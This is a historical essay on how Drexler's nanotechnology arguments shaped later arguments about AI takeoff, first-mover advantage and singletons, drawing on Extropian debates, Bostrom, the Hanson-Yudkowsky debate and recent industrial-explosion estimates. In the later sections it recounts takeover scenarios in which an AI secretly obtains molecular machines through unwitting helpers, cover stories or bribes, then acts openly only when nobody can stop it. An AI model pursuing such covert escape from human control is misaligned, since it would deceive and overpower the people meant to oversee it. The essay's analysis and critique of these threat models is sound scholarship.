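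This argument directly substitutes AI for the assembler. If robots can run every mine, power station and factory, including the factories that make robots, then industry as a whole can copy itself without waiting for more workers. It would copy itself much more slowly than Drexler's replicators, because it would still have to build ordinary factories. Gubrud doubted that one country would gain a decisive lead with assemblers, and slower growth would make such a lead even harder to get.

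### The Extropians discuss the first builder

Much of the later argument developed on the Extropians mailing list, whose members discussed life extension, nanotechnology and machine intelligence. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson says he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and an open debate ran on the list from 6 to 20 September 1998.

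Nick Bostrom posted the most direct combination of the two subjects on 8 September. In a message headed *Singularity: The nanotech-uploading argument* (1998), he started from a general assembler and reasoned as follows:

1. Assemblers make it possible to scan a human brain and run it as a computer program, known as an upload.
2. They also make very fast computers possible. Bostrom cited Drexler's sketch of a mechanical computer the size of a sugar cube with a million times the processing power of a brain.
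3. The best human minds, running on such machines, would each experience more than two thousand years in a day.
4. They would use that time to design better computers, and would test their designs in a molecular laboratory that works as fast as they think.

Bostrom thought all this could happen in under 24 hours. The arithmetic is right, since a million days is about 2,700 years. The argument also doesn't depend on knowing how to write an intelligent program, because the method copies intelligence that already exists. But it assumes a working assembler and a practical way to scan a brain, which are the hardest parts. The 24 hours include no obvious time for developing the scanner.

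In his contribution to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, Bostrom considered nanotechnology and superintelligence separately. With nanotechnology alone, he expected very fast progress but no singularity, because designing complex machines would be an enormous task. It would probably take several years before people made most things with it. With superintelligence alone, he did not expect anyone to turn the Earth into a giant computer in a few days, but he thought important features of the world might still change in a very short time. He thus attributed sudden change to superintelligence rather than to the assembler, whereas Drexler had hoped that design-ahead would have designs ready when assemblers arrived.

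Another comment in the collection, apparently by the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg, examined what it called "dominant technologies", which would give their first owner practically unlimited power over everyone else. People had proposed superintelligent AI, nanotechnology and nuclear weapons as examples. Sandberg thought nuclear weapons had already failed the test, since the United States could not control their development worldwide. He set four conditions:

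- No other technology can stop the dominant one, including simple methods such as hiding.
- The owner is far enough ahead to prevent anyone from developing a competing technology.
- The owner can detect attempts to develop one.
- The owner is clearly willing to use its power, even if desperate groups might strike back irrationally.

He doubted that either AI or nanotechnology would meet them, because each would emerge from earlier research, with competing groups and early prototypes. Gubrud had made a similar case about assemblers the year before. By 1998, people on the list were discussing more generally which technologies might give their first builder an advantage, with AI and nanotechnology as two possibilities.

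### Yudkowsky and self-improving AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky set out a simple model of runaway progress in a 1996 essay, "Staring into the Singularity". Hanson quoted it during the 1998 debate, in a message included in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), a collection of posts by Hal Finney, Hanson and others. Suppose that researchers need two years to double the speed of computers, and that computers as intelligent as people take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The computers now think twice as fast, so they do the next two years' worth of work in one year. The doubling after that takes six months, and so on. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

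2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

The number of replicators doubles at a fixed interval because a new one works no faster than its parent, but in Yudkowsky's model the interval shrinks. If the starting speed is 1, the speed after *t* years, measured at the end of each doubling, is 4/(4 − *t*). The table compares this with doubling every two years.

| Years elapsed | Doubling every two years | Yudkowsky's model |
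|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | No finite value |

Hanson objected that more thinking had not shortened the doubling time in the past. The world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching effect on computer hardware, and he doubted that twice as many hardware researchers would halve the doubling time. He also argued that engineers make the easiest improvements first, so the work gets harder as they get better at it. If each doubling needs twice as much thought as the one before, computers that think twice as fast only keep pace, so every doubling still takes two years and there is no explosion.

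Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the passage to illustrate positive feedback, not to describe a plausible scenario. The passage left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in the quality of thought, which he expected to cause sudden spikes in progress. He claimed that with computing power equal to a human brain's and the resources of a Manhattan Project, he could produce an AI with superhuman scientific ability within five years. He said the singularity would follow "somewhere between one hour and one year later".

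Yudkowsky relied on Drexler for the last part of this forecast. An AI that thinks quickly still needs equipment that can turn its designs into hardware quickly, and Yudkowsky wrote that he was "assured of the existence of fast infrastructures by Dr. Drexler". If Drexler ever doubted that anyone could program such fast computers, Yudkowsky would reassure him in turn. Each would then be trusting the other's optimism about the other's field. Yudkowsky admitted that he knew of nobody who knew enough to project the whole course of events.

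He described the AI itself as a "seed AI", a program that can improve its own code and may start out far less capable than a person. He did not take this account from Drexler. In *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* he wrote that the program's runaway growth could take a fraction of a second. Hanson asked what he based such conclusions on, if not on comparison with other kinds of growth. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, quotes his answer: "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work". He expected "sharp snaps and bottlenecks", since he thought tasks were either easy or very hard for the AI programs of the time. In *Singularity Analysis*, a longer response to the debate, he again reasoned from the details of a particular seed AI. Nobody had built that program, so the evidence for the fastest part of his forecast was an untested design.

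Nanotechnology was also a reason for him to hurry. He expected the threat of nanotechnological war to make nuclear annihilation "look sane", and he thought reaching the singularity quickly through AI would avoid this danger. In *The Plan to Singularity*, written around 2000, he said he intended to spend his life making the singularity happen. But he did not want power for the first builder. In 1998 he had declared that his first allegiance was to the singularity and not to humanity, because he expected superintelligent machines to understand morality better than people do. By 2001, in *Creating Friendly AI*, he was working on how to give a self-improving AI benevolent goals, and he thought its designers should prepare for a hard takeoff.

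### The origin of "hard takeoff"

An early datable use of "hard takeoff" is in Vinge's reply to his commentators, *Singularity: Vinge responds* (1998), which Hanson forwarded to the list on 16 September 1998. Vinge listed three possibilities: no recognisable singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. He saw a "high possibility of a hard takeoff" if the singularity came through AI.

The expression may well be older, since Vinge used it without defining it, and Hanson's comment on his work, written before the open debate, already quotes the words "soft take-off". Another list message from that September describes human intelligence enhancement as having a "relatively long takeoff time", so the image was familiar to more than one person. Vinge later gave a partial definition in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), saying that in a soft takeoff the complete transition takes years,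 and people may disagree about when it began and ended.

In the message, Vinge rated as most likely a "very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution", in which the new intelligence arises from many small connected systems and nobody in particular owns it. He thought the next most likely outcome was that programmers would fail to manage the complexity of their software and there would be no singularity. The message does not connect the term "hard takeoff" with assemblers or with a single winner. In this original sense, the term describes the speed of the change, and the claim that one group would control the result needs a separate argument.

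### Bostrom's papers, 1997 to 2003

Bostrom's first paper on the subject, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998, drafted in 1997), also made no claim about a winner. It estimated that matching a human brain would require between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. If computers continued to improve at the same rate, supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024.

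Once AI reached human level, Bostrom expected superintelligence to follow soon. AI systems would help build better ones, and investors would see much larger returns from each improvement. Even if the software stopped improving, faster processors would double the speed of thought every 18 months. That doubling is slow compared with the days or months in Vinge's account, and Bostrom gave no date for the final step. Molecular nanotechnology appears only in a note about computers of the more distant future and in a postscript he added in 2005.

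Bostrom made stronger claims in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He wrote that the change from roughly human-level AI to full superintelligence might take "days rather than years", and that the first superintelligence might be "unrivalled", able to bring about almost any outcome and to defeat any attempt to stop it. It could kill other agents, persuade them or block their interference.

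Bostrom expected a superintelligence to develop molecular manufacturing quickly and use it to produce weapons "probably capable of safely disarming a nuclear power". This answers, at least in theory, the objection that an AI confined to a computer could not threaten a country with nuclear missiles. But the military part of the argument still depends on something like an assembler, or on another technology just as powerful.

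Bostrom also argued that superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology, because it might protect people from nanotechnological war or terrorism. Superintelligence would then provide the protection that Drexler had expected from active shields. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive it and then face the risks of superintelligence as well. He concluded that the safest course was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". But the argument doesn't account for how timing might change the size of each danger. People who built superintelligence after surviving nanotechnology might know how to make it safer than people who rushed to build it first.

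### What changed between the two arguments

Power comes from the number of machines in the assembler argument and mainly from better designs in the AI argument, although copying still matters in the latter. Bostrom pointed out in 1998 that one AI might be able to load another's skills directly, so only the first would need the training. In 2003 he noted that an extra copy of an artificial mind would cost almost nothing apart from the hardware. Copying software avoids the problem of making every part, which had troubled the designers of self-copying factories, but each copy needs a computer to run on. An owner with a thousand suitable computers can start a thousand copies almost immediately, but must build or take more hardware to run any more.

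The argument also shifted from what a government would do with assemblers, which Drexler thought depended on its aims and institutions, to what the machine itself would do, which was the question Bostrom and Yudkowsky asked. In his 1998 comment, Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into park benches, though he found it hard to see why anyone would build one. In the 2003 paper, the example was paperclips, and a well-meaning team could cause the disaster by mistake.

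This made the values of the first system as important as the character of the leading force had been for Drexler. Bostrom and Yudkowsky initially disagreed about how much people could influence the outcome. In November 1998 Bostrom wrote that Yudkowsky thought the world after the singularity could take care of itself, while Bostrom thought its course might depend on choices people made beforehand. Bostrom also kept Drexler's older fear, warning in his 2003 paper that the developers might build a superintelligence to serve only themselves.

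The limits on growth were also different for AI. Replicators run short of power, cooling or raw material, and engineers can estimate roughly when. A self-improving AI may instead run out of improvements it knows how to make, and nobody had a comparable way to estimate when. A 1999 exchange on the list shows how far this had changed the discussion. One participant thought the future depended on how hard AI turned out to be. If it was very hard, the participant expected nanotechnology to arrive relatively slowly too, and enhanced humans to have a good chance of staying in charge.

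The philosopher Max More argued in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* that even very fast minds would have to wait for the results of experiments, raise money and persuade other people to cooperate. He expected a "Surge" rather than a singularity. But he made an exception if advanced nanotechnology and robots already existed, because physical changes could then happen quickly. As that exception shows, assemblers let proponents of the AI argument assume that changes in the physical world would keep up with the machine's thinking. If assemblers work less well than Drexler hoped, an AI with excellent designs could still have to wait years for factories.

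### How much was borrowed

The citations show that Bostrom and Yudkowsky clearly borrowed from Drexler on one point, the physical power that a superintelligence could acquire. In 2003 Bostrom cited *Engines of Creation* for molecular manufacturing and its uses, among which he listed weapons that could disarm a nuclear power. Yudkowsky named Drexler as his authority for fast hardware, and Bostrom's upload argument used the computer Drexler had proposed.

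Bostrom cited other writers for the idea that superintelligence could arrive suddenly. His footnote to the "singularity hypothesis" cites Vinge's essay and the 1998 debate. He also wrote that superintelligence might be "the last invention humans ever need to make", which closely follows a famous sentence of Good's, although he did not list Good among his references. This step in the argument therefore comes mainly from Good and Vinge. Writers on AI would still have had an argument for an intelligence explosion if Drexler had never written about assemblers.

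These writers also knew one another, so ideas could pass between them without a citation. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom thanks Finney, Hanson, Sandberg and McCluskey, all of whom took part in the Extropians list or in Hanson's debate. Yudkowsky's parody of that debate, included in the selected posts, is written in the style of the King James Bible. In it, the singularity reveals itself in turn to Vinge, Drexler, Hanson and Yudkowsky, and each understands it in terms of his own field. Hanson compared Vinge to Drexler, complaining that neither had publicly defended his dramatic opinions about the speed of change. This was somewhat unfair to Drexler, who had at least published a calculation of how fast replicators could multiply.

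Other similarities are weaker evidence of Drexler's influence. Bostrom wrote in 1998 that the path to superintelligence had no natural stopping point where opponents could draw a line, much as Drexler had argued about biochemistry and computing in 1986. Bostrom may have remembered the passage, but anyone who considers a ban on gradual research could arrive at the same thought. Yudkowsky wrote that he would have put the chance of a singularity at 5 percent when Lenat ran EURISKO, the program Drexler had used as his main example of automated design. EURISKO was well known among people interested in AI, so either man could have found it without the other.

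The first builder's advantage is the hardest part of the argument to trace. Drexler stated it for both AI and nanotechnology in 1986. Good's basic argument does not include it, and Vinge's favoured scenario had no single owner. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom made a similar claim about an unrivalled superintelligence without citing anyone for it. Two years later, in his paper on the singleton, he cited *Engines of Creation* for a decisive lead in either technology. Drexler is the only documented source for this step, but Bostrom need not have taken it from him, because people had been asking since the atomic bomb what the sole owner of a decisive weapon might do.

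## Whether one group could outgrow the rest of the world

The assembler argument and the AI argument both assume that a small group, or a single machine, can grow without help from the wider economy. Drexler's replicator needs only chemicals and power, and Yudkowsky's seed AI rewrites its own program. No company or country has grown this way. Companies and countries buy most of what they use and copy most of what they know from others, so their growth depends on everyone else's.

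Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this assumption in four blog posts between 27 and 30 November 2008, during a longer debate about how fast AI could improve. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) later collected the posts and their comments on them. "Foom" is slang for an AI's sudden runaway improvement.

### What a nanotechnology leader would still need

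Yudkowsky began the first post, *Total Nano Domination*, with computing. Engineers use computers to design better computers, yet no country or company has turned an early lead in computing into control of the world. He attributed this to the supply chain, using Douglas Engelbart's team as an example. The team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968 and hoped to use its tools to build better tools. But a team like that still has to buy its chips from Intel and its electricity from a power company, and it cannot improve either.

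Yudkowsky borrowed a number from nuclear physics, *k*, to describe this. Here *k* is the average number of further improvements that each improvement leads to. If *k* is above 1, improvements multiply. If it is below 1, each improvement leads to a limited total, counting itself, of

1 + k + k<sup>2</sup> + … = 1/(1 − k)

Suppose that each advance in computing leads to 1.2 more across the world, but only 0.3 of those happen inside one company. Progress across the world would continue, but the company alone would stall after about 1.4 improvements, counting the original advance. Doing more of the work in-house would raise the company's *k*, the number of further advances each one leads to inside the company. But Yudkowsky doubted that Engelbart's *k* would have passed 1 even if he had made his own chips and generated his own power.

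Molecular manufacturing could let one group run nearly its whole supply chain itself, because atoms can serve as ready-made parts and a factory that builds solar cells can power itself. Yudkowsky imagined a hundred groups working on replicators, one of which succeeds a week before the rest. At the speeds that Drexler and Freitas had calculated, a week seems long enough to take over the world.

He then gave two reasons why it might not be. Replicators are not weapons, so a group that wanted to rule would also have to design weapons, surveillance devices or some other means of governing. Drexler expected such designs to be ready in advance. Yudkowsky thought *Nanosystems* was properly cautious everywhere except on debugging, where Drexler assumed that parts fail visibly, at once and without side effects. He pointed out that people already control every bit in a computer, yet it still takes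 millions of programmers to make the bits do something useful.

Self-replication also comes by degrees. A machine might make 50, 90 or 99 percent of itself and still need one expensive chip from outside. Suppose 25 countries are racing and sharing some of their results. By the time one has machines that copy themselves from whatever materials are at hand, others have machines that copy themselves from prepared chemicals, and they still have their nuclear missiles.

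This seems to conflict with the arithmetic of imported parts, in which a factory's growth changes abruptly once it can make the last component it had been importing. But a rival slightly behind can keep up for a while by using a stockpile. If its machines can make everything except chips, and chips are one percent of their mass, 10,000 tons of stored chips are enough for a million tons of machinery. The leader's ability to make that last one percent becomes decisive only when the rival runs out of chips.

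The leader also needs to do research very quickly. Yudkowsky imagined that several countries already have nanofactories and are racing to make uploads, which are human minds running as computer programs. One team succeeds a day before the others. Its uploads think ten thousand times as fast as people, so an hour is more than a year of thinking time for them. They use it to improve themselves and reach a hundred thousand times human speed. The next hour gives them over ten years, and they reach a million times human speed.

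A smaller advance could have a similar effect. Suppose one state makes its uploads think 50 percent faster and keeps the method to itself for 50 minutes. At these speeds its rivals do about a year's work in that time, while its own uploads do a year and a half. Yudkowsky supposed they might use the extra half-year to find two more improvements of the same size. They would then think 3.4 times as fast as at the start, compared with 1.5 times for a rival that had just found the first improvement.

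He concluded that races become less stable as competitors take over more of their own supply chain and research. Today a battery that performs 50 percent better in the laboratory is a minor news story, because somebody has to build a factory before it changes anything. If every army could rebuild its weapons at once, the same news could cause an international crisis.

Yudkowsky did not offer this as a forecast, because he expected somebody with such powerful computers to build a dangerous AI first. He also accepted that if uploads came before nanofactories, the first uploads might run at a hundredth of human speed and give nobody an advantage.

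Readers raised two good objections under *Total Nano Domination*. One asked whether faster researchers would get faster results from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. They would not, because the machine takes just as long to run however fast they think. Another, Rasmus Faber, pointed out that if intelligence has an upper limit, a 30-minute lead only means reaching the limit 30 minutes earlier. That matches the result for replicators, where the leader's advantage lasts only as long as its original lead. Someone replied that half an hour might be enough to break into the other teams' computers.

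### Why Hanson expected growth to stay shared

Hanson replied the same day with extracts from *Dreams of Autarky*, an essay he had written nine years earlier (Hanson, 1999). He argued that people who expect dramatic change tend to imagine future machines and communities as far more independent than they are likely to be. Autarky means producing everything one needs without trading.

Hanson traced the mistake to human history. A living cell makes most of what it needs, and for most of the human past a small tribe did too. People have come to rely on goods made far away, from parts made elsewhere, only in the last few centuries. Specialisation saves far more than the cost of shipping goods around the world, partly because specialists who work near one another improve their methods faster. Hanson suspected that people still picture the self-sufficient tribe when they imagine the future.

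Even if Hanson is right about the psychology, the machines might still work as described. His economic argument is stronger. He noted that the United States and similar economies spent about 15 percent of their output on manufacturing and only about 5 percent on the physical equipment for it. Nanotechnology by itself could make that equipment cheap. A nanofactory that could turn any design into a product would also have to handle quality control, waste and errors without human help, and he thought this would take far better AI than anyone had.

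A lone winner, in his account, would need a technology that meets two conditions:

- **Progress in the field depends only on advances in that field**, and a small group can keep making those advances by itself.
- **Progress in that field alone is enough** to let the group overpower everyone else.

He wrote that the world had "not yet seen a technology fitting this description". Chips, for example, do not fit it. Each generation is harder to design than the last, and the industry can afford the work only because a richer world buys more chips.

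Hanson accepted that growth could speed up. By his figures, the world economy doubled about every 200,000 years before farming, every thousand years before industry, and every fifteen years in the twentieth century. Another jump of the same proportions would cut the doubling time to between one and three months. He expected the whole economy to make such a jump together, as it mostly had before.

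A group with a thousandth of world output has to double its output about ten more times than everyone else to match them. If the rest of the world keeps doubling every fifteen years, a group that grows twice as fast would need about 150 years to catch up, and its rivals would copy its methods long before then. A group that doubles every year would need nearly eleven years, and one that doubles every month would need ten months. So Hanson's point about trade doesn't rule out a lone winner, since a self-sufficient group could be wasteful and still win if it grew fast enough. But it does mean that anyone who predicts a lone winner has to explain a very large difference in growth rates.

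Hanson had been making this case for years. In a 1996 mailing-list message, he challenged the claim that nanotechnology would make it cheaper to produce almost anything at home than to ship it in. He wrote that the costs of inventing, retooling and selling would remain, and that these have little to do with how efficiently a machine handles matter. Three years later, a correspondent told him that a sudden takeover would probably require at least a small country or a major corporation. Hanson accepted the correction and revised the essay.

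Yudkowsky answered that engineers automate whatever they have to do a trillion times, which is why nobody supervises the individual transistors on a chip. He said nanotechnology would create the same pressure to automate and would remove people from the factory floor. He compared the result to an ordinary computer, which rarely sends difficult calculations to distant specialised machines even though sending data is almost free. But he agreed that automation would probably spread gradually, with fewer operators looking after larger systems.

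Hanson replied that automation and local production are different things. One group could automate one step and another the next, and they could ship parts to each other. In a later post, part of which the Seasteading Institute quotes, he suggested that people had generalized too far from the personal computer, and wrote that "there is no general law of increasingly local production." The growth of large data centres since then supports him on computing. Neither man had evidence about molecular factories, because none had been built.

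### How expecting a winner can help to create one

Two days later, in "Total Tech Wars", Hanson changed the subject from what technology allows to what people believe about it. He reasoned as follows:

1. Every important new technology helps some people more than others, so people can always describe it as a contest.
2. People can treat any contest as a total war if they believe that the other side wants complete victory and that surrender would be unacceptable.
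3. People who believe this stop cooperating, stop sharing what they know and stop tolerating disagreement among themselves.
4. The other side sees this and has to respond in the same way, even if it wanted peace.

A total war therefore exists as soon as any substantial group believes it does. A group that expects a lone winner and keeps its results secret also makes that outcome more likely, because sharing and copying normally stop one competitor from pulling far ahead.

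A small example shows how little suspicion this requires. Suppose two laboratories can each share their results or race. Each gains 10 if both share and 4 if both race. If only one races, it gains 8 and the other gains nothing. A laboratory that is sure its partner will share does best by sharing too. If it thinks there is a chance *p* that its partner is racing, its expected gain is 10(1 − *p*) from sharing and 8(1 − *p*) + 4*p* from racing, so racing is better once *p* is more than one third. If both laboratories are that suspicious, both race and each gains 4 instead of 10, even though the technology has not changed.

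Hanson admitted that if one group made the last breakthrough in brain emulation when computers were already cheap, it could become enormously rich and might use the money to gain an overwhelming military advantage. Other groups with good evidence that it meant to do so might have to treat this as a war. But he wanted a specific argument that AI was different from other big technologies. He added that governments had wasted a great deal of money on races they thought they had to win, and that they usually overestimate the benefit of being first.

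Yudkowsky objected to the phrase "total tech war", which he thought inflammatory. In the comments that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, he divided the possibilities according to the technology:

- **Smooth progress.** Nobody pulls far ahead, even if the competitors keep their work secret.
- **Steep progress.** One competitor pulls ahead if they all keep secrets, but not if they share.
- **Cliffs.** One competitor makes a discovery that gives it the option of taking over, however much everyone had shared before.

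Hanson's self-fulfilling war can happen only where progress is steep. Yudkowsky thought progress in nanotechnology was probably steep, while progress in AI was a cliff. He gave illustrative values for an AI that does not share human goals and has just gained a decisive lead: 10 for trading with people and 1,000 for taking over the universe. If racing against a partner who shares is worth 1,000 instead of 8, racing is the better choice even for someone who fully trusts the partner. Beliefs about the partner then matter much less, and Hanson's advice to avoid talk of war would not help.

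Whether one group could outgrow the rest of the world depends on whether a cliff of that kind exists. Yudkowsky expected AI projects to differ more from one another than nanotechnology projects do, which would make it harder for them to share improvements, and he thought single insights would matter more. He offered these claims as a preview, and Hanson was still waiting for the full argument.

### Yudkowsky's defence of a single winner

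Yudkowsky's reply, *Singletons Rule OK*, distinguished having the option to take over from choosing to do so. He called a technology "winner-take-all" if a local group or machine tends to end up with the *option* of becoming a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with one agency at the top. Whether it takes over depends on its goals. An AI that wants only paperclips would take everything, including the atoms people are made of, while an AI with better goals might leave everyone alone.

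He then argued that a world without any such agency would be worse. If many powers can attack one another, they must spend much of what they have on defence. They would also race to seize resources in space before others do, and Hanson himself had described how much that would waste. Nobody could stop a cruel owner of powerful computers from creating and tormenting huge numbers of conscious minds in private. Yudkowsky wanted at least some rules that hold everywhere. If AI improved too slowly for one system to take over, he would try for a constitution controlled by a majority vote of uploads.

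Hanson agreed that a singleton might be desirable if people could choose which kind to have, but he feared the war that might be needed to create one. To him, telling the world that you are building an AI that will take over sounded like a declaration of war. Yudkowsky replied that he cooperated with the world whenever he went to a supermarket, and that his project had "yet to stab a single person in the throat". Hanson said he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition if he believed the premises. The premise he found hardest to believe was that an AI could double its abilities in something like an hour, and AI researchers he had talked to expected nothing of the sort.

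Some readers of *Singletons Rule OK* were more worried about the singleton. One wrote that he would prefer rival powers and many deaths to any central authority he could think of, because a tyrant would eventually take control and nobody could restore freedom. Another answered that a singleton can dissolve itself if people change their minds about what is right, but nobody can call back a wave of competing space colonists. That would work only if whoever controlled the singleton were willing to dissolve it.

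Hanson's last point was that even if he is right that new AI systems cannot easily take over the world, a project that says it plans for its AI to do so could still provoke "serious and harmful conflict". He asked Yudkowsky to imagine a person who announces that he will step on an ant and then finds that the ant can fight back.

### The assembler as an AI's way out of the computer

An AI acting without people would need a way to build things. If it depended on existing mines, power stations and chip plants, it would still need the people who run them. The assembler offered a way around this dependence, and it returned to the argument about AI as something the AI itself would invent.

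Yudkowsky's "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, describes a scenario in which an AI with an internet connection uses commercial laboratories and an unwitting human helper to obtain a crude molecular machine, then uses that machine to build better ones. He thought the whole process might take about a week. After that, events would move at the speed of the AI's thinking instead of that of human industry.

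The same idea came up in December 2008, in comments reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky's book. Hanson pointed out that the less local manufacturing is, the harder it would be for an AI to build what it needs unnoticed. Yudkowsky answered that a very capable AI could invent cover stories or pay bribes. Hanson said this showed how much intelligence the scenario required. A week-old machine that had done nothing visible except place a small order would have to know enough to build an industry "more powerful than the entire rest of the world".

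Bostrom reproduced Yudkowsky's scenario in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to illustrate part of a longer account of an AI takeover. In that account the AI improves itself, prepares in secret and acts openly only when nobody can stop it. Bostrom warned readers not to dwell on the details, since a superintelligence would probably think of a better plan than any person could.

In the 2022 essay "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky claimed that a sufficiently powerful AI with a modest channel to the outside world could reach "overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure". This would be the most extreme form of autarky, since the AI would need no trading partners. He again used his usual example, nanotechnology, because he thought existing analysis already showed that physics allows enough of it to support his claim. He called the scenario a lower bound on what such an AI could do.

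The best-known criticism is "Diamondoid Bacteria Nanobots", a September 2023 essay by a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal. Titotal looked for research on the machines Yudkowsky described and found a small, mostly theoretical literature and very little laboratory work. Titotal argued that simulation could not replace the missing experiments, because exact calculations quickly require too much computing power as the number of atoms grows, and faster approximations introduce errors. An AI would therefore need a long programme of laboratory work, with equipment, money and many failures. People might notice this work, and they would have time to respond.

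Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that nanotechnology was only one example. If an AI cannot build molecular machines quickly, it may find another way to gain power, just as a strong chess player will beat a weaker one with moves the weaker player cannot predict. This is a fair answer to anyone who concludes that AI is safe because one scenario is unlikely. But the nanotechnology example also explained how an AI could act within days, in secret and without human workers. Another route might lack one or more of these advantages, so defenders would have to argue for each of them again. An AI that relied on robots, for instance, would need factories that people could see.

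### How fast robots could build more robots

Since 2025 several writers have asked how fast industry could grow if AI ran it and robots did the physical work. They call the result an industrial explosion. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, by the researcher Damon Binder in AI Frontiers, explains why better AI would lead to robots that can do this work. A person can operate a robot from a distance, so an AI that can do every remote job can operate one too.

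*The Industrial Explosion* divides the process into stages. First, AI systems direct human workers, which the essay says could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers. The essay estimates that with today's physical technology and full automation of mental work, robots and factories could copy themselves about once a year. The last stage is nanotechnology.

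Binder reached a similar figure by another method, which he explains in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. He used input-output tables, which record how much steel, power, machinery and so on each industry buys from the others, to estimate how fast the economy could expand if labour cost nothing and all output went into growth. For example, if a dollar's worth of automated industry made 70 cents' worth of new industry each year, and the new industry went straight to work, the total would double in about a year. Binder estimated that the economy could double roughly every year, even with heavy regulation.

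Free labour and a decision to put investment in growth above everything else are both large assumptions. A person who reposted the interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is.

Production is much slower at present, with an average doubling time of about three years across all types of robot, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* Output cannot rise far above the trend until companies finish new factories. Most parts would not limit production, but there are too few precision reducers, the gear units that turn the fast spin of a motor into slow, exact movement. Their supply limits humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, some 30 times current output. Epoch AI expects suppliers to raise that limit as demand grows. The example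 still supports Hanson's argument, because a country that wanted to build robots on its own would have to make its own reducers and the machines that make them.

Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, also considers much faster growth, with doubling times as short as a week, and the limits that natural resources would set. Its final stage is atomically precise manufacturing, which is close to what Drexler proposed. The table compares these rates with Drexler's.

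| Kind of growth | Doubling time | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Robot production at the present trend | About 3 years | 30 years |
| Fully automated industry with present physical technology | About 1 year | 10 years |
| Late industrial explosion, on the fastest estimates | About 1 week | 10 weeks |
| Drexler's replicator | 1,000 seconds | 2.8 hours |

In this version of the argument, the assembler comes at the end, after years of growth with ordinary machinery, instead of starting the explosion as it would have in the 1986 version. The great advantage of starting with ordinary machinery is that automated industry could build on the factories that already exist, whereas a single microscopic replicator that copied itself only once a year would grow far too slowly.

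### Whether one country could pull away

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) asks whether the leader in AI could gain a decisive advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. The essay describes its conclusions as tentative. If all countries grow at the same steady rate, their shares of world output never change. But if AI can do all work, a country can turn output into more workers, who make more output, and its growth rate may keep rising. The essay represents this with the equation

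Y(t) = Y<sub>0</sub> / (1 − cY<sub>0</sub>t)

where Y<sub>0</sub> is output at the start, *t* is time and *c* is a constant. Under this equation a country's growth rate is *c* times its output, so a country that is twice as large grows twice as fast. The equation eventually gives infinite output, which cannot happen, so it can describe only the period before some limit takes effect.

Suppose one country starts with 60 percent of world output and grows at 6 percent a year, while the rest of the world grows at 4 percent. The leader's share then rises as follows.

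| Years elapsed | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Most of the change comes after the tenth year. The result also depends on the leader starting with more than half of world output. Countries that trade grow as one economy, so if the leader had only 25 percent, the other 75 percent could trade with one another and outgrow it. The United States has about 25 percent today. The essay suggests that a lead in AI might raise this to about 70 percent, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. Because a share can't exceed 100 percent, an eightfold increase can apply only to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would rise from 1:3 to 8:3.

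How long a lead this requires depends on the doubling time, as it did with replicators. To go from 25 percent to half of world output, a country must triple its output while the others stand still, which takes about 1.6 doublings. That is 19 months if automated industry doubles every year and 11 days if it doubles every week.

Forethought admits that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth very much. If they are right, the argument fails, because it depends on faster growth. The essay also considers several objections that apply even if growth does accelerate.

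Hanson's objection is among them, since no country can make advanced chips without foreign suppliers. In the essay's example, the United States has more than half of world output and suddenly stops trading, and output everywhere falls to a third of its previous level. The American share would stay the same, and growth would make up the loss after 1.6 doublings. If output doubled every week, a government might easily accept the loss. At the annual doubling that present technology might allow, severe shortages would last more than a year and a half, and an elected government might not survive them. The essay describes a gradual withdrawal from trade as more plausible.

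Copying by rivals is a harder problem for the leader, because discoveries are slow and expensive to make but often quick to copy. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technology. The Chinese AI model DeepSeek-R1 followed training methods that American companies had developed. Davidson, who did this research, is less sure about copying than about any other part of the argument.

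History supports both sides of this question. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* notes that output per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. The gap widened despite two centuries of access to British inventions. Copying seems to need capital, skills and a capable government, so it would help China or Germany keep up much more than it would help Mali.

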